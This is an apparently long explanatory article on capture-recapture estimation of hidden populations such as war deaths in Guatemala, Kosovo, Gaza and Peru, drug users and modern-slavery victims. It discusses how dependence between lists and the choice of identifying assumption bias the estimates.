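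Bradley and colleagues' results show how much one term can affect an estimate. With four lists, the data can support an interaction among three of them. In one version of the analysis, more than half of the candidate models included such a term, and the 95% interval for the share of adults under 65 with opioid use disorder was 6.6% to 15.7%. That version counted patients twice if an ambulance had taken them to hospital, because the ambulance and the hospital each recorded the same emergency. After Bradley and colleagues removed these duplicates, the three-way term dropped out and the interval narrowed to 6.3–7.1%.

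### Deaths in Guatemala

Researchers first used these methods to count war deaths in Guatemala, where three projects had collected testimony about killings: the UN-sponsored truth commission (CEH), a Catholic Church project (REMHI) and a human-rights research centre (CIIDH). *The Guatemalan Commission for Historical Clarification* (Ball, 2000) estimated how many of the deaths between 1978 and 1996 each combination of projects had recorded. A later talk, *How many were killed in Guatemala, 1978–1996?* (Hjort, 2023), used the same counts to compare models.

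| Recorded by | Deaths |
|---|---|
| REMHI, CEH and CIIDH | 393 |
| REMHI and CEH | 3,943 |
| REMHI and CIIDH | 634 |
| CEH and CIIDH | 898 |
| REMHI only | 15,955 |
| CEH only | 19,663 |
| CIIDH only | 6,317 |
| At least one project | 47,803 |

REMHI recorded 20,925 deaths and CEH 24,897, with 4,336 in common (3,943 + 393). The two-list estimate from this pair is 20,925 × 24,897 / 4,336, or about 120,000. REMHI and CIIDH give 168,000, and CEH and CIIDH give 159,000. If all three pairs of lists were independent and every death were equally likely to be recorded, these estimates should agree apart from sampling error. One reason they might not, according to Manrique-Vallier and his co-authors, is that witnesses who trusted the Catholic interviewers were less likely to talk to the left-leaning groups behind CIIDH, and vice versa. This would shrink the overlap between REMHI and CIIDH and so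 raise their estimate, which is the highest of the three. Differences in where the projects worked could have the same effect.

Setting only the three-way interaction to zero gives a far larger number:

unseen = (393 × 15,955 × 19,663 × 6,317) / (3,943 × 634 × 898) ≈ 347,000

Among the deaths that CIIDH recorded, the odds ratio between REMHI and CEH is 393 × 6,317 / (634 × 898), or about 4.36, so a death recorded by one of these projects was much more likely to be on the other's list too. Among the deaths that CIIDH missed, independence between REMHI and CEH would imply about 79,600 unseen deaths (15,955 × 19,663 / 3,943). The model assumes that the same odds ratio applies there, so it multiplies the 79,600 by 4.36, giving about 347,000. Adding the 47,803 recorded deaths makes about 395,000 in total.

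The published estimate was 132,174, with a standard error of 6,568. Ball did not use a log-linear model. As CHANCE recounts, the team used a formula from a 1974 textbook, which made a small adjustment for dependence but did not model it:

unseen = (n₁₀₀n₀₁₀ + n₁₀₀n₀₀₁ + n₀₁₀n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ + n₁₀₁ + n₀₁₁)

This amounts to making a two-list estimate for each pair of projects, using only deaths that the third project missed, then averaging the three results, with more weight on pairs with more overlap. The formula doesn't use the number of deaths on all three lists, 393, so it has no factor of 4.4. For the national counts, it gives a total of about 146,000. The choice of formula therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 395,000 and the published figure.

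Dividing the country into regions accounts for most of the rest. In San Martín Jilotepeque, the CEH had recorded 1,347 deaths and the other two projects only 88 between them, because they had hardly worked there. In a national calculation, deaths like these make the overlap look small and so inflate the estimate. Ball therefore estimated each region separately, using only the projects that had covered it adequately. The total includes no unrecorded deaths for San Martín Jilotepeque, although Ball thought there were probably about 2,500. Ball did not divide the data by period, but left out the years before 1978 because none of the projects had covered them well.

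Dividing the data by region would not have fixed the model with no three-way interaction. Its separate estimates for the four regions where all three projects had worked and its formula gives an answer add up to about 218,000 deaths, compared with 205,000 when those regions are pooled and 97,000 in Ball's published figures. Among deaths on CIIDH's list, the odds ratio between REMHI and CEH ranges from 2.2 to 10 in these regions, so uneven regional coverage can't fully explain the national ratio of 4.4. In two other regions that all three projects had covered, no death was on the lists of REMHI and CIIDH but not CEH, so the formula divides by zero. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of standard log-linear models, which need some cases in every combination of lists.

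The table compares the national calculations:

| Calculation | What it assumes | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| REMHI and CEH only | These two lists are independent | 120,000 |
| CEH and CIIDH only | These two lists are independent | 159,000 |
| REMHI and CIIDH only | These two lists are independent | 168,000 |
| Hjort's basic model | All three lists are independent | 139,000 |
| Hjort's five-parameter model | REMHI and CEH are independent among deaths that CIIDH missed | 127,000 |
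| 1974 formula | Each pair is independent among deaths that the third project missed | 146,000 |
| Log-linear model | No three-way interaction | 395,000 |

The basic model fits the data badly. It predicts that 224 deaths appear on all three lists, but 393 do. Hjort's five-parameter model comes within about 50 of every count, and the log-linear model matches all seven exactly. Yet Hjort's model estimates 127,000 deaths and the log-linear model 395,000. They differ because, among deaths that CIIDH missed, Hjort's model puts the odds ratio between REMHI and CEH at 1, and the log-linear model puts it at 4.4. The next section explains why the seven counts can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

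Knowing how the projects worked helps a little in choosing an odds ratio for the deaths CIIDH missed. Ball reported that several popular movements had organised their members to testify to all three projects. Deaths known to those members would be common on CIIDH's list and rarer among the deaths it missed, so an odds ratio of 4.4 is probably too high for the missed ones. But some witnesses also sought further chances to testify because testifying had helped them, which suggests a value above 1. A value of 2 would give a total of about 207,000 deaths.

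The 393 is uncertain. Ball's team compared random samples of 1,122 to 1,412 named victims from each list by hand and scaled up the matches, assuming that unnamed victims overlapped at the same rate. The three samples gave estimates of 357, 364 and 459 deaths on all three lists, and 393 is their average. With the other counts unchanged, the log-linear formula gives a total of 363,000 using the lowest estimate and 453,000 using the highest. The 1974 formula is unaffected because it doesn't use the triple overlap.

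Ball updated the analysis for a 2013 genocide trial with a fourth list and log-linear models. *Lethal during the internal armed conflict in Guatemala (1960–1996)* describes another project, which is re-estimating the deaths and disappearances with more sources and newer methods.

### Hidden groups and repeated reports

Stratification requires the analyst to know which trait makes some cases easier to catch. Latent-class models can be used when nobody recorded that trait. They assume that the population consists of hidden groups, like the severe and mild cases above, and that the lists are independent within each group. They then estimate the size of each group and the chance that a case in it appears on each list.

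A trait can also make a case more likely to appear on one list and less likely to appear on another. For example, according to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019), people killed by the Shining Path guerrillas were less likely than other victims to appear in human-rights organisations' records but more likely to appear in the truth commission's. A latent-class model can represent this by giving each group its own chance of appearing on each list. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle prefer such models to log-linear ones for war deaths because they think differences between victims usually cause the dependence between lists.

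Allowing for hidden groups requires more lists. With two groups and three lists, there are eight unknowns (the total, the relative size of the groups, and six chances of appearing on a list) but only seven counts. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that the number of lists must be at least twice the number of groups, so even two groups require four lists. The version used for Peru allows an unlimited number of groups and relies on a prior to keep most of them small. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate when there are too many groups for the available lists.

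Chao's estimator is less ambitious and gives a lower limit for the total. It uses repeated sightings of the same case, such as several reports of one incident in a single database. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) states it as:

N = n + f₁² / (2f₂)

where n is the number of cases seen at least once, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a database holds 80 incidents, of which 50 have one report, 20 have two and ten have more. Then at least 50² / (2 × 20), or about 62, further incidents went unreported, which makes a total of at least 142.

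If reports of each incident arrived at random and at the same average rate for all incidents, f₁² / (2f₂) would equal the expected number of incidents with no reports. When some incidents attract fewer reports than others, more go unreported than the formula predicts, so it gives a lower limit. According to *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009), Chao suggested using this limit as an estimate when few cases turn up more than twice. The limit still requires reports of the same incident to be independent. If journalists copy each other's stories, f₂ rises and the limit is lower than necessary, but if they avoid stories that a rival has already run, f₂ falls and the limit can exceed the true number.

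## What independence must be assumed, and can it be checked?

Every capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption, called the identifying assumption, that links the recorded cases to the unrecorded ones. With two lists, the assumption is usually that the lists are independent, and this cannot be tested from the recorded cases, however many there are.

The invented lists show why. List A alone recorded 48 cases, list B alone recorded 28, and both recorded 12. Two very different populations would produce those counts:

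| | Population of 200 | Population of 424 |
|---|---|---|
| Share on A only | 24.0% | 11.3% |
| Share on B only | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| Share on both | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Share on neither | 56.0% | 79.2% |
| Odds ratio between the lists | 1 | 3 |
| Expected counts (A only, B only, both) | 48, 28, 12 | 48, 28, 12 |

The lists are independent in the first population and strongly dependent in the second, yet both populations fit the data perfectly. Ten times as many cases would make the three counts less subject to chance, but the two populations would still fit equally well.

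Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that this is true in general by splitting the probability of the data into two parts. The first describes how the recorded cases divide among the combinations of lists, which can be estimated from the data. The second describes how many of the N cases are on at least one list. This part has two unknowns, N and the chance p₀ that a case is on no list, but only one observation, the number of recorded cases. The 88 recorded cases are as compatible with a total of 100, of which the lists missed 12%, as with a total of 1,000, of which they missed 91%. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, prove that an estimate can be relied on to approach the true total as the data grow only if some formula gives p₀ from the way the recorded cases divide. Choosing that formula amounts to choosing the identifying assumption.

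This is why we can't use the seven counts from Guatemala to choose between totals of 127,000 and 395,000 deaths. The log-linear model fits them slightly better than Hjort's five-parameter model, but that is not a good reason to prefer it, because a different model also fits all seven counts exactly and gives a total of about 127,000. This model assumes that REMHI and CEH are independent among the deaths that CIIDH missed, but lets them depend on each other in any way among the deaths that CIIDH recorded.

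Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, ran into the same problem with data on heroin and crack users in England. Drug treatment, arrest and probation records together listed 192,551 people in a year. Four log-linear models fitted the overlaps between the lists perfectly but gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Following the usual rule of leaving out the three-way interaction gives the highest figure, which would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. Experts considered that infeasible. With prison records added as a fourth list, the best-fitting standard model gave an even less plausible total of 1.6 million.

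A good fit is therefore no evidence that the total is right. Analysts have to defend the identifying assumption with knowledge of how the lists came about, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that those who can't defend such an assumption should not produce an estimate.

### How far a wrong assumption moves the estimate

Most of the log-linear estimates described so far assume that the highest-order interaction is zero. With two lists, that means independence. With three, it means that the odds ratio between two lists is the same whether or not a case is on the third. For any estimator that relies on this assumption, Binette and Steorts derive the error in large samples:

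(estimate − N) / N = p₀(e^γ − 1)

Here γ measures how wrong the assumption is, and is zero when the assumption holds. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the estimated number of unseen cases is the true number times e^γ.

With two lists, γ is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, so it is the negative of the term u₁₂ in the log-linear model. Positive dependence between the lists makes γ negative and the estimate too low. In the population of 424, the odds ratio is 3, so e^γ is 1/3. The lists miss 79.2% of cases, so the error is 0.792 × (1/3 − 1), or about −53%, and the estimate is 200 instead of 424.

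With three lists, γ is the three-way interaction u₁₂₃, and e^γ is the ratio of the two odds ratios that are assumed to be equal. If REMHI and CEH were independent among the deaths that CIIDH missed, e^γ would be 4.36 for Guatemala, and the log-linear model would overstate the number of unseen deaths by that factor.

The formula doesn't include sample size, so more data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. It does include coverage, through p₀. An odds ratio of 3 lowers a two-list estimate by 7% if a tenth of all cases are on neither list, but by 60% if nine-tenths are. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested such estimates on logs of AI agents' actions, where the true count was known, and found that they could fail without any visible sign when the model left out a dependence between logs.

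### Unequal catchability

Lists can be dependent even if the people who compile them never communicate. In the earlier example with 100 severe and 300 mild cases, the lists are independent within each group. Across both groups, 12 cases are on both lists and 312 are on neither, so the odds ratio is 12 × 312 / (48 × 28), or about 2.8. A case on list A is more likely to be severe, and so more likely to be on list B.

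Binette and Steorts study a model in which each case has its own chance λ of being recorded. The chance is the same for every list, and the lists are otherwise independent. In a large population, each list then contains N × (mean of λ) cases, and the overlap contains N × (mean of λ²). The two-list estimate therefore approaches:

N × (mean of λ)² / (mean of λ²)

The mean of λ² exceeds the square of the mean of λ by the variance of λ. Whenever some cases are easier to catch than others, this variance is positive, so the fraction is below 1 and the estimate is too low.

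In one of their examples, each case's chance of being recorded (λ) follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 8, so most cases have a small chance and a few have a large one. Out of 1,000 cases, each list would record about 111 on average, with 22 in common, so the two together would record about 200. The estimate would be about 556, or five-ninths of the true number.

"Always" depends on λ being the same for both lists, which Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues don't find plausible for human populations. If the chances differ between lists, the direction of the error depends on whether the cases that are likely to appear on one list are also likely to appear on the other. A trait that makes cases more likely to appear on one list and less likely to appear on the other, like being a victim of the Shining Path in Peru, raises a two-list estimate.

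Adding lists has limited benefit when the share of cases that every list misses stays about the same. Binette and Steorts hold that share at roughly three-quarters while varying the number of lists. For a moderate amount of variation between cases, their formula makes the estimate 52% too low with two lists, 36% too low with three and 39% too low with six, so nearly all the gain comes from the third list. A new list that reached many previously unrecorded cases would still help, because it would lower p₀.

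With three or more lists, unequal catchability can also make the estimate too high. In the three-list version of this Beta model, that happens when cases have, on average, a more than 50% chance of appearing on each list. Lists of hidden harms rarely include close to half of all cases.

### Referral, shared visibility and avoidance

The way sources find their cases can create dependence too. In each row of this table there are really 200 cases:

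| What happens | On A | On B | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| A refers 12 of its other cases to B | 60 | 52 | 24 | 130 |
| Both lists favour well-publicised cases | 60 | 40 | 16 | 150 |
| Half of the people who would be on both lists avoid B | 60 | 34 | 6 | 340 |

Referral happens when one source passes a case to another, for instance when a reporter puts a family in touch with a lawyer. Jones and colleagues call this "precapture". They compare it to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting those again as part of the second catch. The extra overlap doesn't reflect how many fish are in the lake, but it makes the estimate too low.

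Referral is the easiest of these mechanisms to check, because sources sometimes know how a case reached them. Removing the 12 referred cases from list B in the second row brings the estimate back to 200. In practice the correction is less exact, because some referred cases would have reached list B anyway.

Shared visibility also makes the estimate too low. The third row assumes 50 well-publicised cases and 150 obscure ones, with A recording 30 of each kind and B recording 20 of each. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, suspected a similar problem in two official lists of killings by US police. For one list, 26 of the 50 states found deaths only through public media, and victims who attracted media attention were probably more likely to be on the other list too. Differences in trust can lower the estimate in the same way. People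 who trust the government may report to both the police and municipal social workers, while those who don't may avoid both.

Stratifying by publicity would remove this bias if analysts could measure publicity. That is difficult when one list consists of news stories, because a case's publicity is then almost the same thing as its presence on that list.

The estimate is too high when people who report to one source avoid another. Witnesses may give testimony to a group linked to their own political party and avoid its rival, or a lawyer may tell clients not to talk to reporters. Two groups that work in different regions or periods produce the same pattern even if no one avoids either group.

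Several of these mechanisms can affect the same pair of lists and partly cancel out, but positive dependence seems to be more common than negative. Lum and Ball examined lists of killings from five countries, splitting the data by place and time, and found positive dependence in most comparisons between lists, from 68% in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. This suggests that a two-list estimate of hidden killings is more likely to be too low than too high. However, the models they used to calculate dependence assumed no interactions among three or more lists, so the percentages depend on that identifying assumption.

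### What a third list can check

HRDAG's guide to the method addresses the concern that lists from opposing organisations may not be independent, as when victims who reported to a campaign group rarely reported to the state but often reported to a church. HRDAG agrees that such dependence would make an estimate from any two of the lists unreliable, but says that with three or more, analysts can model the dependence instead of assuming that there is none.

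A third list makes it possible to check for dependence between the other two, by calculating the odds ratio between them among the cases on the third. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* used odds ratios this way, following the statistician Janet Wittes, to look for dependence between three dengue surveillance systems. The comparison was limited because one system operated only in a limited area for seven months a year.

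Many studies can't run this check because they have only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture-recapture studies that used French hospital data, eight of which matched it to just one other source.

The check can rule out a model in which all three lists are independent, as it did in Guatemala, where the odds ratio among the cases on list 3 was far from 1. But even an odds ratio of exactly 1 would not show that the other two lists are independent among the cases that list 3 missed. In log-linear terms, the recorded counts can contradict a model that sets a pairwise term to zero, but not one that sets only the highest interaction to zero, because that model doesn't restrict those counts.

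That last assumption might be false if sources refer cases to each other. Jones and colleagues simulated 200,000 people and three independent sources, then had source 1 refer 20% of its cases to source 3 and source 2 refer 30% of its cases there. Anyone recorded by source 3 but not by source 1 is more likely to have come from source 2. Sources 1 and 2 therefore look negatively related among the people source 3 recorded, with an odds ratio of about 0.7, although they are unrelated among everyone else.

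Assuming that all three lists are independent gives an estimate of 154,400 people. A model that allows every pairwise interaction but no three-way interaction gives only about 174,000, because it applies the odds ratio of 0.7 to people not on list 3, for whom the right value is 1. A model in which lists 1 and 2 are independent among people not on list 3 gives about 199,000. This model fits no better than the previous one, so only an analyst who knew about the referrals would have a reason to choose it.

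Even that knowledge may not be enough. In a second simulation of 200,000 people, source 2 was dependent on both of the others, and source 3 also referred a fifth of its cases to source 1. The four models that fit such data perfectly estimate the population at about 153,000, 181,000, 307,000 and 877,000. The true structure needs eight parameters, but three sources provide only seven counts, so no model that can be estimated from the data represents it.

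The assumption is harder to judge with four lists, because it then requires certain ratios of odds ratios to be equal. Few people could say whether that is plausible for a given war or product. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore prefer an assumption about two or three lists that someone can defend, even when more lists are available.

They apply this to deaths in Kosovo in 1999, where four lists together named 4,400 civilians. They assume only that the lists from the American Bar Association (1,528 deaths) and Human Rights Watch (685 deaths) are independent of each other, because the two organisations interviewed refugees from similar parts of Kosovo and made no overt effort to seek out or exclude witnesses who had spoken to another project. The two lists share 108 deaths, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or 9,691. Using all four lists and setting the four-way interaction to zero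 gives 16,941. They find the first assumption easier to believe because they can give reasons for it, though both calculations use the same data.

### Varying the odds ratio

The surest way to satisfy an identifying assumption is to design the data collection around it. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) finds that the choice of assumption has a "dramatic impact" on the result, and argues that analysts should use one they know holds by design. The Atlanta cancer study did this by drawing a random sample of medical records, but journalists, lawyers and support groups don't collect cases that way.

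Without such a design, analysts can calculate the total for a range of assumptions instead of one. This is called a sensitivity analysis. With two lists, the natural quantity to vary is the odds ratio between them, written Γ. Independence implies 112 unseen cases for the invented lists, and an odds ratio of Γ multiplies that number by Γ:

total = 88 + 112Γ

The total is 200 when Γ is 1, 424 when it is 3, and 1,208 when it is 10. If avoidance brought Γ down to 0.5, the total would be 144. It cannot fall below the 88 recorded cases, but it has no upper limit unless the analyst sets a maximum for Γ. An analyst who is confident that Γ lies between 1 and 3 can report a total of 200 to 424, before allowing for sampling error.

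That confidence has to come from outside the two lists, and Lum and Ball took it from other countries. The official estimate of killings by US police in 2003–2009 and 2011 assumed that the two lists were independent and came to 7,427. Lum and Ball replaced that assumption with the odds ratios they had estimated for lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. This raised the total to about 10,000 and the share of killings missing from both lists from 28% to 47%. Calculating back from the published overlaps gives an odds ratio of about 2.4 for a total of 10,000.

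Borrowing odds ratios from other countries works only if the lists there depend on each other in much the same way as the lists being studied. Colombia is a fairly close match, since its lists also included one from the police and one based partly on media reports. The results were similar whichever country supplied the odds ratios. But all five sets of lists record killings, so they offer little guidance on harms that leave no body or police file.

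For Kosovo, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues varied the odds ratio over a narrower range. They thought any dependence would probably be positive, because Human Rights Watch had chosen where to interview partly on the basis of refugees' reports of abuses. Raising Γ from 1 to about 1.4 increases the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. Γ would have to be about 2 for the estimate to reach the 16,941 that the four-list assumption gives, and they considered that a large amount of dependence for these two lists. But Lum and Ball's adjustment for the US implies a Γ of 2.4, so an upper limit that seems high enough for one pair of lists can be too low for another.

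*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* extends this kind of analysis to many lists. It compares cases that are alike in recorded traits such as age, sex and location, and it can focus on two or three lists by looking only at cases that all the others missed. It then assumes that the highest-order interaction among the chosen lists is between −δ and δ. With two lists, this means the odds ratio is between 1/Γ and Γ, where Γ = e^δ.

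The paper applies the method to the 24,692 recorded victims of the war in Peru. With δ set to 0.2, the two largest lists give a range of 53,027 to 72,622 deaths, and combining all the sources into three lists gives 58,593 to 79,918. Both ranges include sampling error. They are fairly narrow partly because a δ of 0.2 allows only odds ratios between 0.82 and 1.22. An odds ratio of 2.4 would require a δ of about 0.9. Comparing similar victims should remove some of the dependence, which supports a smaller δ, but the recorded traits don't include everything that affects whether an organisation learns of a death.

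The three-list result also depends on the minimum value set for estimated probabilities. Some combinations of lists are so rare for certain kinds of victim that their estimated probabilities are close to zero, which can inflate the total enormously. With no minimum, the estimate is 30.7 million deaths, more than the population of Peru in 1980. A minimum of 1% gives about 122,000, 4% gives 70,000 and 10% gives 52,000. The range above uses 4%, the value at which the estimate agrees with earlier studies of the war, so this agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The analysis of the two largest lists is less sensitive to the minimum and gives about 67,000 even at 1%.

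## How accurate have capture-recapture estimates been?

Analysts can sometimes check a capture-recapture estimate against other evidence, such as a fuller count made years later, a household survey, or a known population size, even though they cannot use the lists to test the identifying assumption behind it. Such checks are rare, and the most informative ones concern deaths in Kosovo and Gaza and victims of modern slavery.

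### Kosovo

In *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo*, Ball, Betts and colleagues (2002) estimated how many Kosovo Albanian civilians were killed between 20 March and 22 June 1999. They did this work for the UN tribunal on war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They compiled the four lists that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues later reanalysed. Three came from interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the fourth came from exhumations. The lists held about 10,000 named reports, which the team matched to 4,400 different people. From the overlaps, they estimated 10,356 killings, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122. If so, nearly 6,000 of the dead were on none of the lists. HRDAG recalls that critics doubted such thorough searches could have missed so many people, and that defence lawyers at the tribunal called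 the estimates unscientific.

A much fuller count, the Humanitarian Law Center's *Kosovo Memory Book*, now names 13,625 people who died or disappeared in connection with the war between 1998 and 2000. In *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, Krüger and Ball (2014) compared an earlier version, with 13,517 names, to ten other databases. These included the four lists used for the 2002 estimate, none of which the Center had been able to read in full. Krüger and Ball found no convincing case of a death the Center had missed, and thought that perhaps a hundred at most were still undocumented.

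HRDAG cites the Memory Book as confirmation of the 2002 estimate, while noting that it covers a longer period and includes some military personnel. The verdict depends on how one adjusts for those differences:

| Deaths in the Memory Book | Number | The 2002 estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths, 1998–2000 | 13,517 | 23% lower |
| All violent deaths, March–June 1999 | 9,790 | 6% higher |
| Albanian civilians, 1998–2000 | 8,661 | 20% higher |

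Spagat (2014), in *A Triumph of Remembering*, got the figure of 9,790 by restricting the Memory Book to violent deaths in the same three months. It falls well inside the interval, but it includes soldiers, police officers, Serbs and Roma, whereas the estimate was for Albanian civilians. Krüger and Ball counted 8,661 Albanian civilians over all three years, so the number for the three months must be smaller, which puts it below the interval's lower limit of 9,002. By this stricter comparison, the estimate was at least 20% too high.

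The strict reading may be unfair, because Krüger and Ball also point out that other databases may list as civilians some people whom the Center later identified as fighters. If the 2002 lists contained many fighters, the estimate covers fighters too. But it is 6% too high even when compared with all 9,790 violent deaths. The method estimates only the unrecorded deaths, and the error is a larger share of those. Assuming the 4,400 recorded people all belong in the count, the estimate of unrecorded deaths was about 10% too high if the true total is 9,790, and at least 40% too high if the total includes only Albanian civilians.

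Spagat had expected the estimate to be somewhat high, because a false record, like a duplicate, adds more than one death to it. The Center has rejected 2,881 reported deaths from the period as unconnected with the war, including those of 1,308 people who turned out to be alive. Some of these false reports were probably on the lists in 2002.

Failed matches inflate an estimate in the same way. *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths* (Jewell, Spagat and Jewell) suggests a way to make the interval reflect doubtful matches. A coder who is 70% sure that two records describe the same death would enter that probability. A computer would repeat the estimate many times, treating the pair as a match in 70% of the runs. The spread of the results shows how much the total depends on the doubtful pairs.

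The estimate for Kosovo as a whole is fairly accurate partly because larger errors in its parts cancel out. Compared with the Memory Book's count of violent deaths, the estimate was 25% too high in the north, 37% too high in the south and 22% too high in the east, but 13% too low in the west. Spagat also found that it tended to be too high early in the three months and too low towards the end, which he attributes to problems in the underlying lists.

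Its accuracy also depended on the choice of model. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, applied four standard methods to the same 4,400 people:

| Method | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All lists independent | 7,400 | 7,100–7,700 |
| Latent classes (hidden groups) | 10,400 | 8,500–14,600 |
| Average over many patterns of dependence | 12,600 | 9,800–16,500 |
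| Log-linear model, adding dependences one at a time | 14,300 | 12,500–16,500 |

The highest estimate is nearly twice the lowest, and their intervals are far apart. The latent-class model did best if the right comparison is with 9,790 deaths. But if the estimates should be compared with deaths of Albanian civilians alone, the true number is below 8,661, and assuming that all the lists were independent may have produced the closest estimate. One team's analysis of Kosovo came close, but that doesn't show that another team with the same lists would have.

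There is also a risk of circular reasoning. HRDAG treats the Memory Book as evidence that the estimate was right, while Spagat treats the estimate as evidence that the Memory Book is complete. The agreement between the two figures cannot establish both claims, because the Memory Book and the lists behind the estimate could have missed the same deaths. The matching by Krüger and Ball is better evidence of completeness, although Ball had also led the 2002 study. A household survey published in 2000 estimated 12,010 violent deaths between January 1998 and September 1999, and the Memory Book has 12,965 for the same months. But the survey's interval ran from 5,500 to 18,300, so it would have been consistent with a much smaller count too.

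### Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) estimated deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. It matched three lists: hospital records from the Palestinian Ministry of Health, responses to the ministry's online survey, and obituaries on social media. Averaging the results of several models with different dependences between the lists gave an estimate of 64,260 deaths (interval 55,298 to 78,525).

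Because two of the three lists came from the ministry, the direction of any remaining bias is hard to determine. Families who dealt with the ministry may have been more likely to appear on both of its lists, which would make the estimate too low. Or families may have filled in the online form mainly when a hospital had not recorded the death, which would make it too high. The choice of model mattered here too, as the intervals from the plausible models together ranged from 47,457 to 88,332.

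A year later, *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) provided a check that used none of these lists, a survey of 2,000 households. Interviewers asked one person in each household to name everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and say what had happened to each of them. Of the 9,729 people named, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's population before the war, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths.

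That total is 17% higher than the capture-recapture estimate, but the survey covered six more months of war, so the two totals should differ. A fairer comparison is the share of deaths that the ministry's own count had missed by the end of each period:

| | Capture-recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period from 7 October 2023 | To 30 June 2024 | To 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
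| 95% interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Ministry's count | About 39,100 | 49,090 |
| Share missed by the ministry | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Share missed at the ends of the interval | 29–50% | 23–43% |

The 39.1% is the survey team's restatement. Jamaluddine and colleagues put the share at 41%, which implies a ministry count nearer 37,900. If the ministry had missed 34.7% of deaths by the end of June, the two counts would put the true total at about 58,000 to 60,000, which is 7–10% below the capture-recapture estimate and within its interval. This assumes that the ministry's coverage stayed the same, but it may have improved as late reports came in.

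Spagat and colleagues describe the agreement as a rare case of one method validating another. The agreement is strong evidence that the ministry missed a substantial share of deaths, and it contradicts claims that the ministry inflated the toll. But neither figure is precise enough to show whether the capture-recapture estimate was off by 5% or 25%.

The survey has biases of its own. Its interviewers couldn't enter Northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled from those places. They also couldn't interview households in which everyone had died. Spagat and colleagues calculated that higher mortality in the inaccessible areas could raise their estimate by 7–27%. A 7% rise would put the share of deaths that the ministry missed at 39%, almost exactly the capture-recapture figure, and a 27% rise would put it at 49%. Leaving out the interviewing team that recorded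 the most deaths lowers the share to 23%. The close match between the survey's 34.7% and the capture-recapture figure of 39.1% is therefore partly luck.

### Modern slavery

Modern slavery includes forced labour, forced sexual exploitation and forced marriage. Silverman estimated for the British government that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. Various organisations had recorded 2,744 of them. The estimate formed part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. No later count or survey shows whether it was right.

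Binette and Steorts found an indirect way to test such estimates, by treating one list as the whole population. British local authorities, for example, had recorded 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. An analyst can set the local authorities' list aside, estimate its total from how those 40 people overlap across the other lists, and compare the estimate with the true figure of 94.

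Repeating this with lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia gave 11 datasets with known totals, from 77 to 4,812 people. In one of them no person appeared on two of the remaining lists, so Binette and Steorts left it out of their averages. The percentages in the middle column convert their average errors, which they report as logarithms:

| Method | Average estimate | 95% intervals that contained the true total |
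|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model, adding dependences one at a time | 16% too low | 90% |
| All lists independent | 25% too low | 88% |
| Average over many patterns of dependence | 29% too low | 80% |
| Latent classes | 41% too low | 60% |

All four methods gave estimates that were too low on average, and individual estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about two. The lower ends of the intervals were much more reliable, falling below the true total in almost every case. With so few datasets, one more miss would change a method's coverage by about ten percentage points, so the table is weak evidence about which method is best. The ranking would be different on the Kosovo lists, where the latent-class model came closest to the 9,790 violent deaths and the stepwise log-linear model gave the largest overestimate.

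Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but they also explain why the test may make the methods look better than they are. Everyone in a test population is on the hidden list, so at least one organisation had already found them. People whom no organisation has found may be much harder to reach, and the test doesn't measure how well the methods estimate their number.

In the earlier example with 100 severe and 300 mild cases, lists A and B gave an estimate of 200 cases instead of 400. Suppose we test the method on a third list, which contains 50 of the severe cases and no mild ones. We would expect list A to contain 20 of those 50, list B to contain 14, and 5.6 to be on both. The formula then gives 20 × 14 / 5.6 = 50, which is correct, so the method would pass this test even though it misses half of all cases.

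The test datasets also had very little overlap, with at most 23 people on two or more of the remaining lists. Small overlaps produce wide intervals, which are more likely to contain the true total but are less useful.

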